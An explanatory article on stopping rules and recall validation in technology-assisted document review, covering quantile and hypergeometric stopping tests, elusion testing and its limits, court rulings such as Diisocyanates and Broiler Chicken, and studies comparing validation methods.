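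The guide describes this as the most rigorous of three common methods, but the estimate is much too rough for deciding when to stop. Finding 20 relevant records in a sample of 500 suggests 200 in the collection, but is consistent with about 130 to 305. If the true number is 150, the team will read all 5,000 records because it will never reach 200. If it is 300, the team may stop at 200 with a third of the relevant records still unread.

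Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated how often a team aiming for 95% recall would succeed if it relied on a sample of 1,000 from the collection of 20,000 records with 500 relevant. The team would stop too early 48% of the time, have to read everything 29% of the time, and reach its target while saving work only 23% of the time. They also examined a real review of 804,919 records, where the estimate from a random sample was 400 relevant records, give or take 451. To estimate that number to within 5%, the reviewers would have had to screen 638,323 records.

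Yang and colleagues avoid the extra sample by using the model's own scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, ten unread documents with a score of 0.1 should contain about one relevant document, and adding up all the scores gives an estimate of the total number of relevant documents. Their Quant rule stops when estimated recall reaches the target. QuantCI stops when the lower end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval reaches the target. Both rules depend on accurate scores, and scores are least reliable for the last few unusual documents, which a review must find to reach high recall.

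*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The method performed well in the paper's simulations, but it requires running several models together.

### A rule with a guarantee

A team can guarantee a level of recall without estimating how many wanted documents the collection contains. Before the review begins, people read random documents until they find r wanted ones. They hide these from the model and the reviewers, because a model trained on them would rank them and similar documents higher. The team then reviews the collection in ranked order and stops when all r hidden documents have appeared.

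Consider the point in the ranking where recall reaches the target, T. The team stops too early only if all r hidden documents come before that point. Less than a share T of the wanted documents come before it, so a randomly chosen one has a chance of at most T of being among them. In a large collection, the chance that all r are among them is therefore at most

T × T × ... × T = T^r

With 14 hidden documents and a target of 80%, this probability is 0.8^14, or 4.4%, so the team can be 95% confident of reaching its target. With 13 it would be 5.5%, slightly too high. The table shows the smallest number of hidden documents that gives 95% confidence for each target, and how many random documents people must read on average to find them.

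| Recall target | Wanted documents needed | Documents to read if 1% are wanted | Documents to read if 0.01% are wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 9 | 900 | 90,000 |
| 80% | 14 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 590,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 2,990,000 |

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the ranking. If the ranking is bad, the last hidden document appears late and the team reads more. Cormack and Grossman proposed a version called the Target method, which uses ten hidden documents for a 70% recall target. Lewis and colleagues showed that nine are enough and that ten guarantee slightly over 74% recall.

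In a lawsuit where 10% of the documents are relevant, people would need to read only about 140 random documents to certify 80% recall. The rule becomes impractical when relevant documents are rare. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a collection of one million documents contains 100 relevant ones. An exact calculation for so few relevant documents reduces the number that reviewers must find by random sampling from 59 to 39 for 95% recall, but finding 39 still means reading about 386,000 documents before the ranked review begins.

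Like any recall figure, the guarantee covers only the collection the sample came from. It also depends on correct coding. If someone marks an irrelevant document as wanted and hides it with the others, the model may rank it near the bottom, and the team would then have to read almost everything to reach it.

### Why overshooting is expensive

A team that reviews until it has found all 14 hidden documents can be 95% confident of at least 80% recall, but it will usually go well past 80%. Its recall will average r ÷ (r + 1), where r is the number of hidden documents, or 93% when r is 14. The last wanted documents also take the most reviewing to find, because the gaps between them grow as the team moves down the ranking.

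Lewis and colleagues reduce the overshoot by hiding more documents and letting the team stop before it has found them all. With 22 hidden documents, for instance, the team can stop at the 21st. The chance that at least 21 of the 22 come before the 80% recall point is

0.8^22 + 22 × 0.8^21 × 0.2 = 4.8%

which is still below 5%. They call this the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound rule, because it treats the stopping point as a quantile, a position that a given share of the wanted documents must come before. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, it gives these stopping points:

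| Hidden documents | Stop when this many have appeared | Average recall at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 129 | 111 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A slightly larger sample can be worse than a smaller one. The team has to find every hidden document whether there are 14 or 21, so with 21 it puts more work into the sample and also stops reviewing later.

Lewis and colleagues measured how much reading was required on a collection of about 160,000 news articles, using nine topics and 100 random samples of each size. One difficult topic covered about 3% of the articles. With 14 hidden documents, the worst of the 100 runs required people to read 152,324 articles, almost the entire collection. The worst case required the least reading with 129 hidden documents. For another topic, the worst case required 14 times as much reading with 14 hidden documents as with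 30.

Larger random samples did not always save money. Only 0.24% of the articles were about Algeria, so finding each relevant one for the sample meant reading about 410 others. But the model recognized relevant articles easily and found all of them within 6,400 articles. Reviewing longer than necessary therefore could not cost much, and the smallest sample was the cheapest.

A litigant may also dislike exceeding its recall target because the extra documents go to its opponent. Lewis and colleagues note that a party required to produce 80% of the responsive documents is not happier to produce 90%. For a medical team, the only drawback of exceeding the target is the extra time.

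### Testing what remains unread

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen developed a test that a review team applies when it thinks it has found enough wanted records. The team works out how many wanted records would have to remain unread for recall to be below the target. It then reads a random sample of the unread records and calculates the probability of finding as few wanted ones as it did if that many remained. If the probability is below 5%, the team stops.

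Suppose the team has screened 8,000 of its 20,000 records and found 490 relevant ones. Recall is below 95% only if at least 26 relevant records remain among the other 12,000, since 490 is 95.1% of 515 but only 94.96% of 516. The team now screens the remaining records in random order. If 26 were relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be approximately

(1 − n ÷ 12,000)^26

This probability falls below 5% after about 1,300 records, so the team can stop if it screens that many at random and finds none relevant. If it finds one, it needs to screen about 1,970 in total. The exact version of this calculation is a hypergeometric test, which accounts for drawing records without replacement.

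The run needed here is 26 times as long as the popular run of 50, and the required length varies by collection. One of the reviews that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen replayed had 47 relevant records among 5,999. When the model had found 45 of them, 5,029 records were still unread, and the team would have had to rule out that three or more of these were relevant. That would have taken a run of about 3,200 randomly chosen records with no relevant ones. Another review had 13 relevant records among 3,369, and a run of about 690 would have been enough.

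Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tried a version without random sampling, which treats the latest stretch of ranked records as if it were a random sample. This should be cautious, because the ranked records should have at least as high a proportion of relevant ones as the unread records. In their replays, this version saved 17% of the work on average and missed the 95% target in 0.95% of runs. The version with random sampling saved 15% and missed the target in 3.29%. Both saved much less than the 41% from stopping after 50 irrelevant records, but several of the test collections had fewer than 1,000 records, and savings were generally greater in larger collections.

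### Checking until the test passes

A test with a 5% risk of error has that risk each time a team uses it. If a team tests a review on up to ten fresh samples, stopping at the first pass, and the review stays below its target throughout, the chance that it wrongly passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The Zelis agreement lets a party sample again after a failed test, so a review that stays just below 70% gets several chances to pass.

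The same problem affects teams that keep checking one sample. Lewis and colleagues describe a widely used rule in which the team estimates recall from a random sample after every batch and stops as soon as the estimate reaches the target. Suppose the sample contains ten wanted documents and the target is 80%. The team stops when it finds the eighth. Its estimate is then 80%, but its true recall averages only 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, and has a 68% chance of being below 80%. This happens because the team stops the first time the estimate reaches the target, which is sometimes due to luck.

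Lewis and colleagues avoid this by deciding before the review which hidden document will end it. The team can check after every batch because only finding that document can stop the review, and the 5% risk already covers that event. A team that prefers separate tests can make each one stricter. If it expects to run up to ten, allowing each a 0.5% risk keeps the total below 5%. For an 80% recall target, each fresh sample would then need 24 wanted documents instead of 14.

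Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally solve this problem, although a team using their test may repeat it after every record. They think it matters little in practice because their replays missed the target less than 5% of the time. This result is reassuring but not a proof, and some of the replays could not have missed the target because they had already reached it when random sampling began.

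### How the rules compare

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, testing 15 stopping methods, each with a range of settings, in 223 simulated screening runs on 81 real collections. The table gives results for some of these methods with a 95% recall target.

| Method | Runs that missed the target | Average recall |
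| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypergeometric test | 0% | 100% |
| Quantile rule (Lewis and colleagues) | 0% | 100% |
| QuantCI | 0% | 100% |
| Curve fitted to the rate of discovery | 23% | 84% |
| Total estimated from an opening random sample | 51% | 89% |
| Total estimated from model scores | 91% | 24% |

Rules that stop after a run of irrelevant records have no recall target, and their average recall was about 35%. The knee method averaged 90%, but in a tenth of cases its recall was 36% or less. The "2399" rule averaged 99%, partly because 37 of the collections had fewer than 2,399 records, so the simulated team read every record in them.

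The hypergeometric test was the only method that never stopped before reaching its target at any setting. However, with a 95% target, simulated teams using it still screened on average 34% of the records they could have left unread. The figure was 48% for QuantCI and 52% for the quantile rule, not counting the work of finding the hidden documents. A test with 95% confidence is allowed to fail in one run out of 20, so a test that never fails is stricter than necessary. Repke and colleagues suggest lowering the confidence level, which reduced the extra screening by 23% on average without causing misses.

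Finn Müller-Hansen, who helped invent the hypergeometric test, also co-wrote this comparison. Repke and colleagues disclose this, and the code and simulation results are public. A bigger concern is that they left out most collections with fewer than 1,000 records or in which less than 1% of records were relevant, so their results show little about how the methods perform when relevant documents are very rare.

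Yang and colleagues had judged the ranked version of the hypergeometric test much less favorably. On news articles with a 70% recall target, it cost 12.3 times the minimum, compared with 2.4 times for both QuantCI and the knee method. They object to judging rules by how often they reach the target, because a rule that never stopped would get a perfect score. Repke and colleagues reply in effect that a medical team cannot accept a rule that often stops too early, however little it costs. Each position suits a different kind of user, since a litigant with a 70% target has good reason to focus on cost and a Cochrane team has good reason to focus on missed studies.

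Methods also tend to do better in their inventors' tests than in other people's. The plain Quant rule tracked its recall targets fairly well for Yang and colleagues, but in the newer comparison the rule based on the same idea missed its target in more than 90% of runs. Sneyd and Stevenson's method, which fits a curve to the rate at which relevant documents appear, reliably reached 70% recall in their tests and left 42% of the documents unread. When Repke and colleagues tested curve fitting, it missed an 80% recall target in 32% of runs. These rules depend on accurate scores or smooth curves, which a new model or collection may not provide.

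The same caution applies to stopping rules that software learns from past reviews. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) describes a single model trained to stop at whatever recall level the user chooses. The model compared well with other methods on six standard test collections, but this does not guarantee its recall on a new collection.

### Newer guarantees and different goals

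Conformal risk control is a general method for setting a cut-off that keeps an expected error rate, such as the share of wanted documents a search misses, below a chosen limit. The developer tries different cut-offs on a labeled sample and picks one that keeps the error low enough, with a small allowance for the sample's size. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but it requires the sample to resemble the documents people will apply the cut-off to. It covers the average error over many uses, while a related method, Learn then Test, gives a confidence level for the particular cut-off chosen.

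*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) connects both methods to document review and treats the hypergeometric test as the closest existing counterpart to its own guarantees for a fixed collection. It notes that the general methods apply to procedures fixed in advance and do not determine how many labels a search needs or where those labels should come from. They therefore suit the frozen model of TAR 1.0 better than a ranking that changes with every batch. They also don't solve the problem of rare documents, because a labeled sample that contains no wanted documents gives almost no information about recall.

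When a language model scores every record once, reviewers do not have to decide when to stop reading, but they still need a cut-off score. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash estimated the probability that each record belonged in a review, and the software excluded records that scored below 0.5. Across five sets of records on sepsis, this method missed four relevant records out of 16,645 screened, and its recall ranged from 94% to 100%. Lewis and colleagues note that their quantile rules can also set a cut-off in a finished ranking of this kind.

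Two other papers question whether recall should determine when to stop. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once there is enough evidence for the decision the review is meant to inform, because more screening may not change the answer. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticizes existing rules because they count relevant documents without considering what each one contains. Stopping based on the evidence could save a great deal of work when the first 20 trials settle the question. But the unread trials may differ from those already found. A model trained on trials in adults may rank trials in children low, so a result that looks stable may hold only for adults.

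### What teams do in practice

*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (Scotti, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,271 reviews published between 2017 and 2024 by Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and the journal *Environmental Evidence*. In 96 of them, the reviewers let software exclude some records without a person reading them. Fifty-seven of those 96 reviews did not report a stopping criterion, and only seven discussed possible biases or limitations.

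The omission may be less serious than it sounds, because many of the 57 teams that didn't describe their stopping criterion probably relied on the threshold in Cochrane's trial classifier, which its developers had tested and published. Scotti and colleagues count any automatic cut-off as a stopping criterion, and 79 of the reviews they studied used this classifier. Of the 38 teams that described their criterion, 20 aimed for a level of recall and 13 used a rule of thumb. Nine of those 13 excluded records below a fixed probability, which ranged from 0.1% to 70%, and none of the nine gave evidence for the figure they chose.

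Guarantees are uncommon partly because few screening platforms include a statistical stopping test. Covidence, Rayyan and EPPI-Reviewer can all rank records, but of the major platforms that Repke and colleagues discuss, only NACSOS had a built-in test. Some do not show users the figures needed to run a test elsewhere. EPPI-Centre directs its users to an outside calculator for the hypergeometric test. It hopes to add a similar tool but worries that people will treat the suggested stopping point as certain.

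Another reason is that statistical rules are harder to understand. Boetje and van de Schoot decided against them because they wanted a procedure that reviewers without advanced statistical knowledge could use. Official guidance has not encouraged teams to make the effort either. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues noted in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) that the *Cochrane Handbook* did not recommend stopping early and gave no guidance on how to tell a sound stopping rule from a poor one. Under the main reporting standard for systematic reviews, authors were expected to describe their automation tools but not to justify when they stopped.

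One proposal is that a stopping rule for a full systematic review should let the team choose its recall target, provide a confidence level, and have no settings that the team could choose well only after seeing the results. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row meets none of these conditions. A team that stops for lack of money or time can still use a statistical test to report how much it may have missed.

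Lawyers face additional obstacles because they often cannot change how their commercial software selects documents, and they add documents from keyword searches or other cases partway through a review. Lewis and colleagues designed their rule to work whatever order people read the documents in, but someone still has to code a random sample before the review begins. Many legal teams would rather stop by a rule of thumb and sample afterwards, when they know whether the other side is likely to object.

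Dolin, Langford and colleagues observe in *A Simulation Study Assessing a Stopping Rule* that reviewers who use ranked screening often still screen every record instead of stopping early. Scotti and colleagues found 19 reviews that did so. Twelve of those teams saved some work by having two people check the records that the model ranked highly and only one check the rest.

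## The elusion test

A legal team that stops reviewing by a rule of thumb still has to show how many wanted documents it missed, usually with an elusion test. Reviewers read a random sample of the null set, which is the unread documents, and count the wanted ones. Reading more of the documents that the model selected cannot replace this sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* proves that, without assumptions about the model, reviewers' labels on selected documents cannot rule out that every unread document is wanted.

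### From a sample to a recall figure

Dividing the number of wanted documents in the sample by the size of the sample gives the elusion rate. Multiplying that rate by the size of the null set gives an estimate of how many wanted documents the review missed, and from there

estimated recall = found ÷ (found + elusion × size of null set)

Suppose a review finds 40,000 responsive documents and leaves 800,000 unread. The team samples 2,000 of the unread documents and finds that 20 are responsive, so elusion is 1%. That suggests the review missed 8,000 responsive documents, which would make recall 40,000 out of 48,000, or 83%.

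A different sample of 2,000 might have contained 14 or 27 responsive documents. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from 0.61% to 1.54%, which corresponds to about 4,900 to 12,300 missed documents and recall of roughly 76% to 89%.

Lawyers and judges often describe a sample by its margin of error instead of its size, as the judge in *Rockford* did. For instance, they might call a sample of 385 "plus or minus 5%". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* argues that this makes recall estimates sound far more precise than they are, because the stated margin does not apply to recall.

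Suppose the review had found only 4,000 responsive documents, with the same null set and sample. Elusion is still 1% and the review still missed about 8,000 documents, but recall is 4,000 out of 12,000, or 33%. A low elusion rate therefore doesn't by itself show that recall is high.

### When the sample contains no wanted documents

If none of the 2,000 sampled documents had been responsive, the formula would have put recall at 100%. The team could not honestly claim that, but it could calculate how high elusion might still be. If a share e of the null set is wanted, the chance that a sample of n documents contains none is

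(1 − e)^n

This chance falls to 5% when e is about 3 ÷ n, so the team can be 95% confident that elusion is no higher than that. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For a sample of 2,000, the limit is 0.15%, or 1,200 missed documents. Recall is then at least 97% if the review found 40,000 documents, but could be as low as 77% if it found 4,000.

A party that reports only the estimate benefits from a small sample, which Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, calls a perverse incentive. When elusion is 1%, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no responsive documents, which would let the party report perfect recall. But with no responsive documents in the sample, elusion could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. In the example, that would mean 48,000 missed documents, so the sample shows only that recall is at least 45%.

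The estimate also tends to be too high when samples are small. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25% and the team samples 100 documents from the selected set and 100 from the rest. The estimates average 31%, because a sample of the rest with too few relevant documents raises the estimate more than one with too many lowers it. For the same reason, a symmetrical margin of error around the estimate is often wrong.

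The example in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* shows how far estimated recall can be above its lower confidence bound. A search flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Nobody has read all the flagged sentences, so the team samples both those and the rest. It finds 100 relevant sentences among 500 flagged ones and none among 300 of the others. The simple estimate is that the search found 6,000 relevant sentences and missed none, for 100% recall. But the team can say with 95% confidence only that the search found at least 4,983 and missed at most 853, which means recall of at least 85%.

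### How large the sample must be

A team can work backwards from the recall it wants to show. If it has found F documents and wants to show recall of at least T, it can have missed no more than F × (1 − T) ÷ T. Dividing that number by the size of the null set gives the highest elusion rate the team can accept, and the rule of three turns the rate into a sample size:

n ≈ 3 × size of null set × T ÷ (F × (1 − T))

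For a target of 75%, this is nine times the size of the null set divided by the number of documents found. The table shows the results for a null set of 800,000 documents.

| Documents found | Most the review can have missed | Highest acceptable elusion | Sample needed, if it contains no wanted documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 | 13,333 | 1.67% | 180 |
| 4,000 | 1,333 | 0.167% | 1,800 |
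| 400 | 133 | 0.0167% | 18,000 |

A 95% target would require samples about six times as large. No standard sample size can suit all three reviews. A sample of about 2,400, the size used in the "2399" stopping rule that Yang and colleagues tested, is far larger than the first review needs and far too small for the third.

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, illustrates this with a sample of 383 documents, the size review software suggests for a 5% margin of error. The sample comes from a null set of 100,000 documents and contains five responsive ones, so the review missed between 400 and 3,000 responsive documents. Recall is between 91% and 99% if the review found 30,000 responsive documents, but between 57% and 91% if it found only 4,000.

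The sample sizes in the table are minimums, which are enough only if the sample contains no responsive documents. In the second ACEDS example, with 4,000 responsive documents found and a 75% recall target, the highest acceptable elusion is 1.33%, and the minimum sample is about 225. If true elusion is 0.65%, true recall is 86%, well above the target. But a sample of 225 would still contain at least one responsive document about three times in four, so the review would usually fail the test. ACEDS calculates that a sample of 1,078 can contain up to seven responsive documents and still support the 75% target. The same review would fail about 40% of the time even with this larger sample, so a team that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to sample more documents.

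A tester cannot avoid reading a large sample by choosing the documents more cleverly. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* proves that the number of unread documents a test must examine grows in proportion to the size of the null set divided by the number of misses the test has to rule out. Suppose there are two null sets of 800,000 documents, one with no wanted documents and the other with 1,333 scattered at random. A tester who reads 60 documents from the second set has about a 90% chance of finding none of the 1,333. The results would then be identical to those from the first set, so the tester would have to reach the same verdict on both. A simple random sample needs only a small multiple of the theoretical minimum number of documents.

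The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, guidelines from an AI policy group and an engineers' association, still suggests default sample sizes of 6,000 documents for testing what search terms excluded and 1,200 for exclusions based on metadata, such as dates. Lawyers may depart from these figures. If search terms had excluded ten million documents and a sample of 6,000 contained no responsive ones, as many as about 5,000 of the excluded documents could still be responsive. The Future Society/IEEE concede that when responsive documents are extremely rare, there may be no sample that is both affordable and precise enough to be useful, and lawyers then need some other kind of evidence.

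### The Diisocyanates ruling

An elusion test covers only the null set that the team samples. This limitation was the main issue in the *Diisocyanates* case, in which buyers accused manufacturers of conspiring to raise the price of chemicals used in polyurethane foam. The manufacturers had collected more than ten million documents. They planned to cut these down with search terms, run TAR on what remained, and test only the documents that TAR left unread.

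Francis (2021), the court's special master in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, ruled on the plan and explained it with an example. After the search terms are applied, 100,000 documents remain. Based on a random sample, an estimated 3% of them, or 3,000, are responsive, so the manufacturer pauses when it has found 70% of that number, or 2,100. At that point 30,000 documents are unread, and based on an elusion sample, an estimated 5% of these, or 1,500, are responsive. Recall is therefore 2,100 out of 3,600, or 58%, and the review has to resume. The elusion test has shown that the opening estimate of 3,000 was too low.

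But the test could not detect bad search terms. The manufacturers' terms matched between 29% and 55% of the documents they had collected, depending on the company, while the buyers' terms matched between 67% and 87%. The manufacturers had not systematically tested what their terms excluded. They wanted "in person" to match only in documents that also named a competitor. Francis pointed out that an email about an in-person meeting with "Joe" would then never have reached the TAR stage.

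Francis rejected recall calculated for the TAR stage alone because it leaves out the responsive documents that search terms have already removed. In an example from Maura Grossman, the buyers' expert, a party collects a million documents, of which 100,000 are responsive. Its search terms remove 600,000 documents, including 30,000 responsive ones. TAR then finds 49,000 of the remaining 70,000 responsive documents. The party reports 70% recall but has found only 49% of the responsive documents it collected.

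Recall multiplies from one stage to the next:

end-to-end recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 × ...

If the search terms had kept only half the responsive documents, end-to-end recall would have been 50% × 70%, or 35%, but the elusion test on the TAR stage would still have shown 70%. The multiplication is exact as long as the team measures each stage on the documents that reach it. A TAR recall figure from an unculled collection may not apply, because documents that contain the obvious words are probably easier for both the search terms and the model to find.

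Human review of the selected documents adds another stage. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, calculate that if search terms, TAR and reviewers each had 70% recall, together they would find 34% of the responsive documents. At 85% each, they would find 61%, or 72% without the search terms. Three equally good stages would each need about 91% recall to reach 75% overall.

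Judges do not always do this multiplication. In *Biomet*, the judge thought that TAR had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". Grossman and Cormack estimated the recall of the company's search terms at about 60%, so end-to-end recall must have been lower.

Francis also thought the buyers' proposal, a much broader test that would have checked the reviewers' coding as well, went beyond what the law requires. He recommended denying both sides' motions, and the court adopted his recommendation in September 2021. The manufacturers later measured the combined recall of the search terms and TAR, which ranged from 74% to 89%, and the special master accepted those results in 2022, according to The Sedona Conference.

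### Documents that people have already coded

The elusion formula assumes that the reviewers' coding is correct. Documents they coded responsive by mistake count as found, which inflates recall. A responsive document that they read and rejected is left out of the calculation, because it is neither among the documents found nor in the null set.

In Redgrave's test, contract lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive. Suppose the reviewers in the first example did the same. Of the 60,000 responsive documents they read, they accepted 40,000 and rejected 20,000. Another 8,000 responsive documents remain unread. True recall is 40,000 out of 68,000, or 59%, but the elusion test still gives 83% because it leaves out the 20,000 that the reviewers wrongly rejected.

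Whoever codes the sample can also make mistakes, and each sampled document in that example stands for 400 others. A coder who overlooked five of the 20 responsive documents would raise estimated recall from 83% to 87%. Coders who know that a sample comes from the null set also have reason to expect irrelevant documents, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* warns that nobody can put a limit on the resulting error.

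*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* offers a partial correction. If the team knows that its coder recognizes at least 75% of responsive documents, it can divide the upper limit on elusion by 0.75. In the first example, this reduces the lower limit of the recall interval from 76% to 71%. The correction accounts for coding mistakes in the sample of unread documents, but not in the rest of the documents.

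Francis knew that reviewers make mistakes, but noted that courts had generally not required parties to account for those mistakes when calculating recall. He reasoned that by the time anyone calculates recall, it is too late to correct the reviewers, and that a responsible party will have checked their work along the way. He suggested that a court could instead ask for slightly higher recall, such as 72% or 75% where it would otherwise have accepted 70%.

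That allowance is enough only if reviewers are careful. A 75% result on the elusion test corresponds to true recall of 70% if reviewers wrongly reject about 9% of the responsive documents they read. If they reject a third of them, true recall cannot exceed 67%, even if the null set contains no responsive documents.

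## Blind sampling of the whole collection

Counting the responsive documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected requires sampling the rejected documents as well as the unread ones. The best-known procedure for this is in Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), which Maura Grossman wrote as the court's special master in *Broiler Chicken*, an antitrust case about the chicken industry. Judges in later cases have told other companies to follow the procedure.

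### The Broiler Chicken order

A party begins the procedure once it reasonably believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents. It divides its collection into three groups and draws a random sample from each.

| Group | Documents | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found | Coded responsive, including privileged documents | 500 |
| Rejected | Read by a person and coded non-responsive | 500 |
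| Unread | Excluded from human review by TAR | 2,000 |

An attachment to a responsive email belongs in the first group only if it is responsive in its own right.

The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of which group each came from or how anyone coded it before. A lawyer who knows the case then codes all of them. This expert may have worked on the original review but must not see the earlier decisions. The party scales up the results:

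found = size of found group × responsive documents in its sample ÷ 500

wrongly rejected = size of rejected group × responsive documents in its sample ÷ 500

unread = size of unread group × responsive documents in its sample ÷ 2,000

estimated recall = found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + unread)

The Zelis agreement uses the same formula with smaller samples. Unlike the elusion formula, this one also corrects the number of documents found, because the expert may reject some that the reviewers accepted.

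The requesting party and the special master receive the recall calculation and a table of all 3,000 documents, showing each one's group and the expert's decision. They also receive a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the producing party had not already produced or marked for production. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they cannot agree, the special master decides. Under the order, a recall estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not settle the matter, because the importance of the missed documents also counts.

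A party that has people read every document instead of using TAR must also pass the test. It has no unread documents to sample, so it samples 500 that its reviewers marked as relevant and 2,500 that they rejected.

The procedure does not test search terms, because the order assumes that the collection left after keyword culling is adequate. In an example from *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, keywords keep 70% of the responsive documents, TAR finds 80% of those, and human reviewers accept 75% of the ones they see. Out of 1,000 responsive documents, the keywords keep 700, the reviewers see 560 and accept 420, so end-to-end recall is 42%. Sampling all three groups would give a recall estimate of 60% (420 out of 700), and an elusion test would give 75% (420 out of 560).

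Another part of the order reduces this gap slightly by letting the requesting party propose a few employees whose email should go straight to TAR without keyword culling. The producing party can dispute the proposal.

### Five million documents

In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, discovery consultant Douglas Forrest compares the two tests on a hypothetical collection of five million documents, using the same sample sizes as the *Broiler Chicken* order.

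| Group | Size | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

The elusion test samples only the last group. It counts all 250,000 documents the reviewers marked responsive as correct, adds the 80,000 responsive documents nobody read, and puts recall at 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups puts it at 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

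Almost all of the difference comes from the rejected group, since correcting the found group alone would lower the estimate only from 76% to 74%. Forrest has chosen very poor reviewers, who rejected 57% of the responsive documents they read (300,000 of 525,000). If they had rejected a third, as the contract lawyers in Redgrave's test did, recall would be about 54%. That is still too low for any of the agreements described earlier, and the elusion test would still give 76%.

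Adding a confidence interval would not make the elusion estimate look less reliable. From 40 responsive documents in a sample of 2,000, the team could say with 95% confidence that between about 57,000 and 108,000 of the unread documents are responsive, which by the elusion formula puts recall between 70% and 81%. The interval accounts for sampling error in the unread group, but not for the 300,000 documents in the rejected group.

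Mixing the samples also limits what the producing party can gain from a strict expert. If the expert overlooks or rejects one in five responsive documents in every group, the three estimates fall to 180,000, 240,000 and 64,000, but recall is still 37%. In an elusion test, the same strictness would reduce only the number of misses, raising recall from 76% to 80%.

This protection is incomplete. The documents reviewers accepted are probably clearer cases, on average, than the responsive ones they rejected. An expert who marks every borderline document as non-responsive would therefore remove a larger share of the misses than of the documents found, and estimated recall would rise. The requesting party cannot easily detect this because it receives only the documents the expert considers responsive.

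### Real reviews measured both ways

Forrest has an interest in the choice of test, having advised plaintiffs in the *Uber* and *Insulin Pricing* cases, where it was in dispute. But other researchers have applied both tests to real reviews.

In 2024, Tom O'Halloran and four colleagues, including Grossman and Cormack, published *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*. They used a real review of 169,000 documents from a collection of more than 300 million. For several measurements, they calculated recall in two ways, by sampling all three groups and by using the elusion method built into another review platform, which ACEDS identifies as Relativity. ACEDS reports five pairs of results.

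| Recall from all three groups | Recall from elusion alone | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 94% | 29 |
| 69% | 89% | 20 |
| 55% | 91% | 36 |
| 42% | 67% | 25 |
| 24% | 40% | 16 |

With a 75% target, the first three results would have comfortably passed the elusion test, but none of them reaches 70% when the sample includes the documents people had coded. The elusion test also ranks the results wrongly, because the one that does best on the fuller test comes third on the elusion test.

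In *Diisocyanates*, Francis suggested an extra two to five points of recall to allow for reviewers' mistakes. That would have been much too small an allowance for the gaps in the table, the smallest of which is 16 points. A larger fixed allowance would not work well either, because the gap varies widely. ACEDS describes these as some of the study's results, so other measurements may have shown smaller gaps. Grossman and Cormack were also comparing a competitor's method with one that Grossman had written into a court order.

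*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by the same five researchers, makes a broader argument for independent coding. It points out that lawyers often use one set of review decisions to train the model, choose when to stop and validate the result. If the reviewers have misunderstood what counts as responsive, the error affects all three steps. The paper proposes including blind judgments in the review itself, which also allows a fair comparison between TAR and reading everything. The researchers tried this in litigation over the accounts of a collapsed insurer.

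Redgrave's June 2026 study provides the starkest comparison, because the two tests gave 100% and 64% for one review. In that review, 24 contract lawyers worked with Relativity's older machine-learning tool. (ACEDS mistakenly attributes the 64% to aiR, the generative AI tool, which reached 88%.)

The contract lawyers coded the 34,409 documents that the older tool selected for review. The team then sampled the remaining 10,595 and found nothing responsive, so the tool reported 100% recall. The expert's blind sample came from the whole collection and contained 73 responsive documents, of which the review had found only 47. That puts recall at 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 75%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

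The percentages that Cormack and Grossman report imply that the contract lawyers had read and rejected 24 of the 26 missed documents, and the tool had set aside the other two. Even a flawless elusion test would therefore have given a recall estimate above 95%.

Redgrave, quoted by ACEDS, says that the figures "answer different questions". The 100% describes the tool's discarded documents, and the 64% describes the combined work of the tool and the people. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, the tool also learns from the mistake and may then rank similar documents too low for anyone to read.

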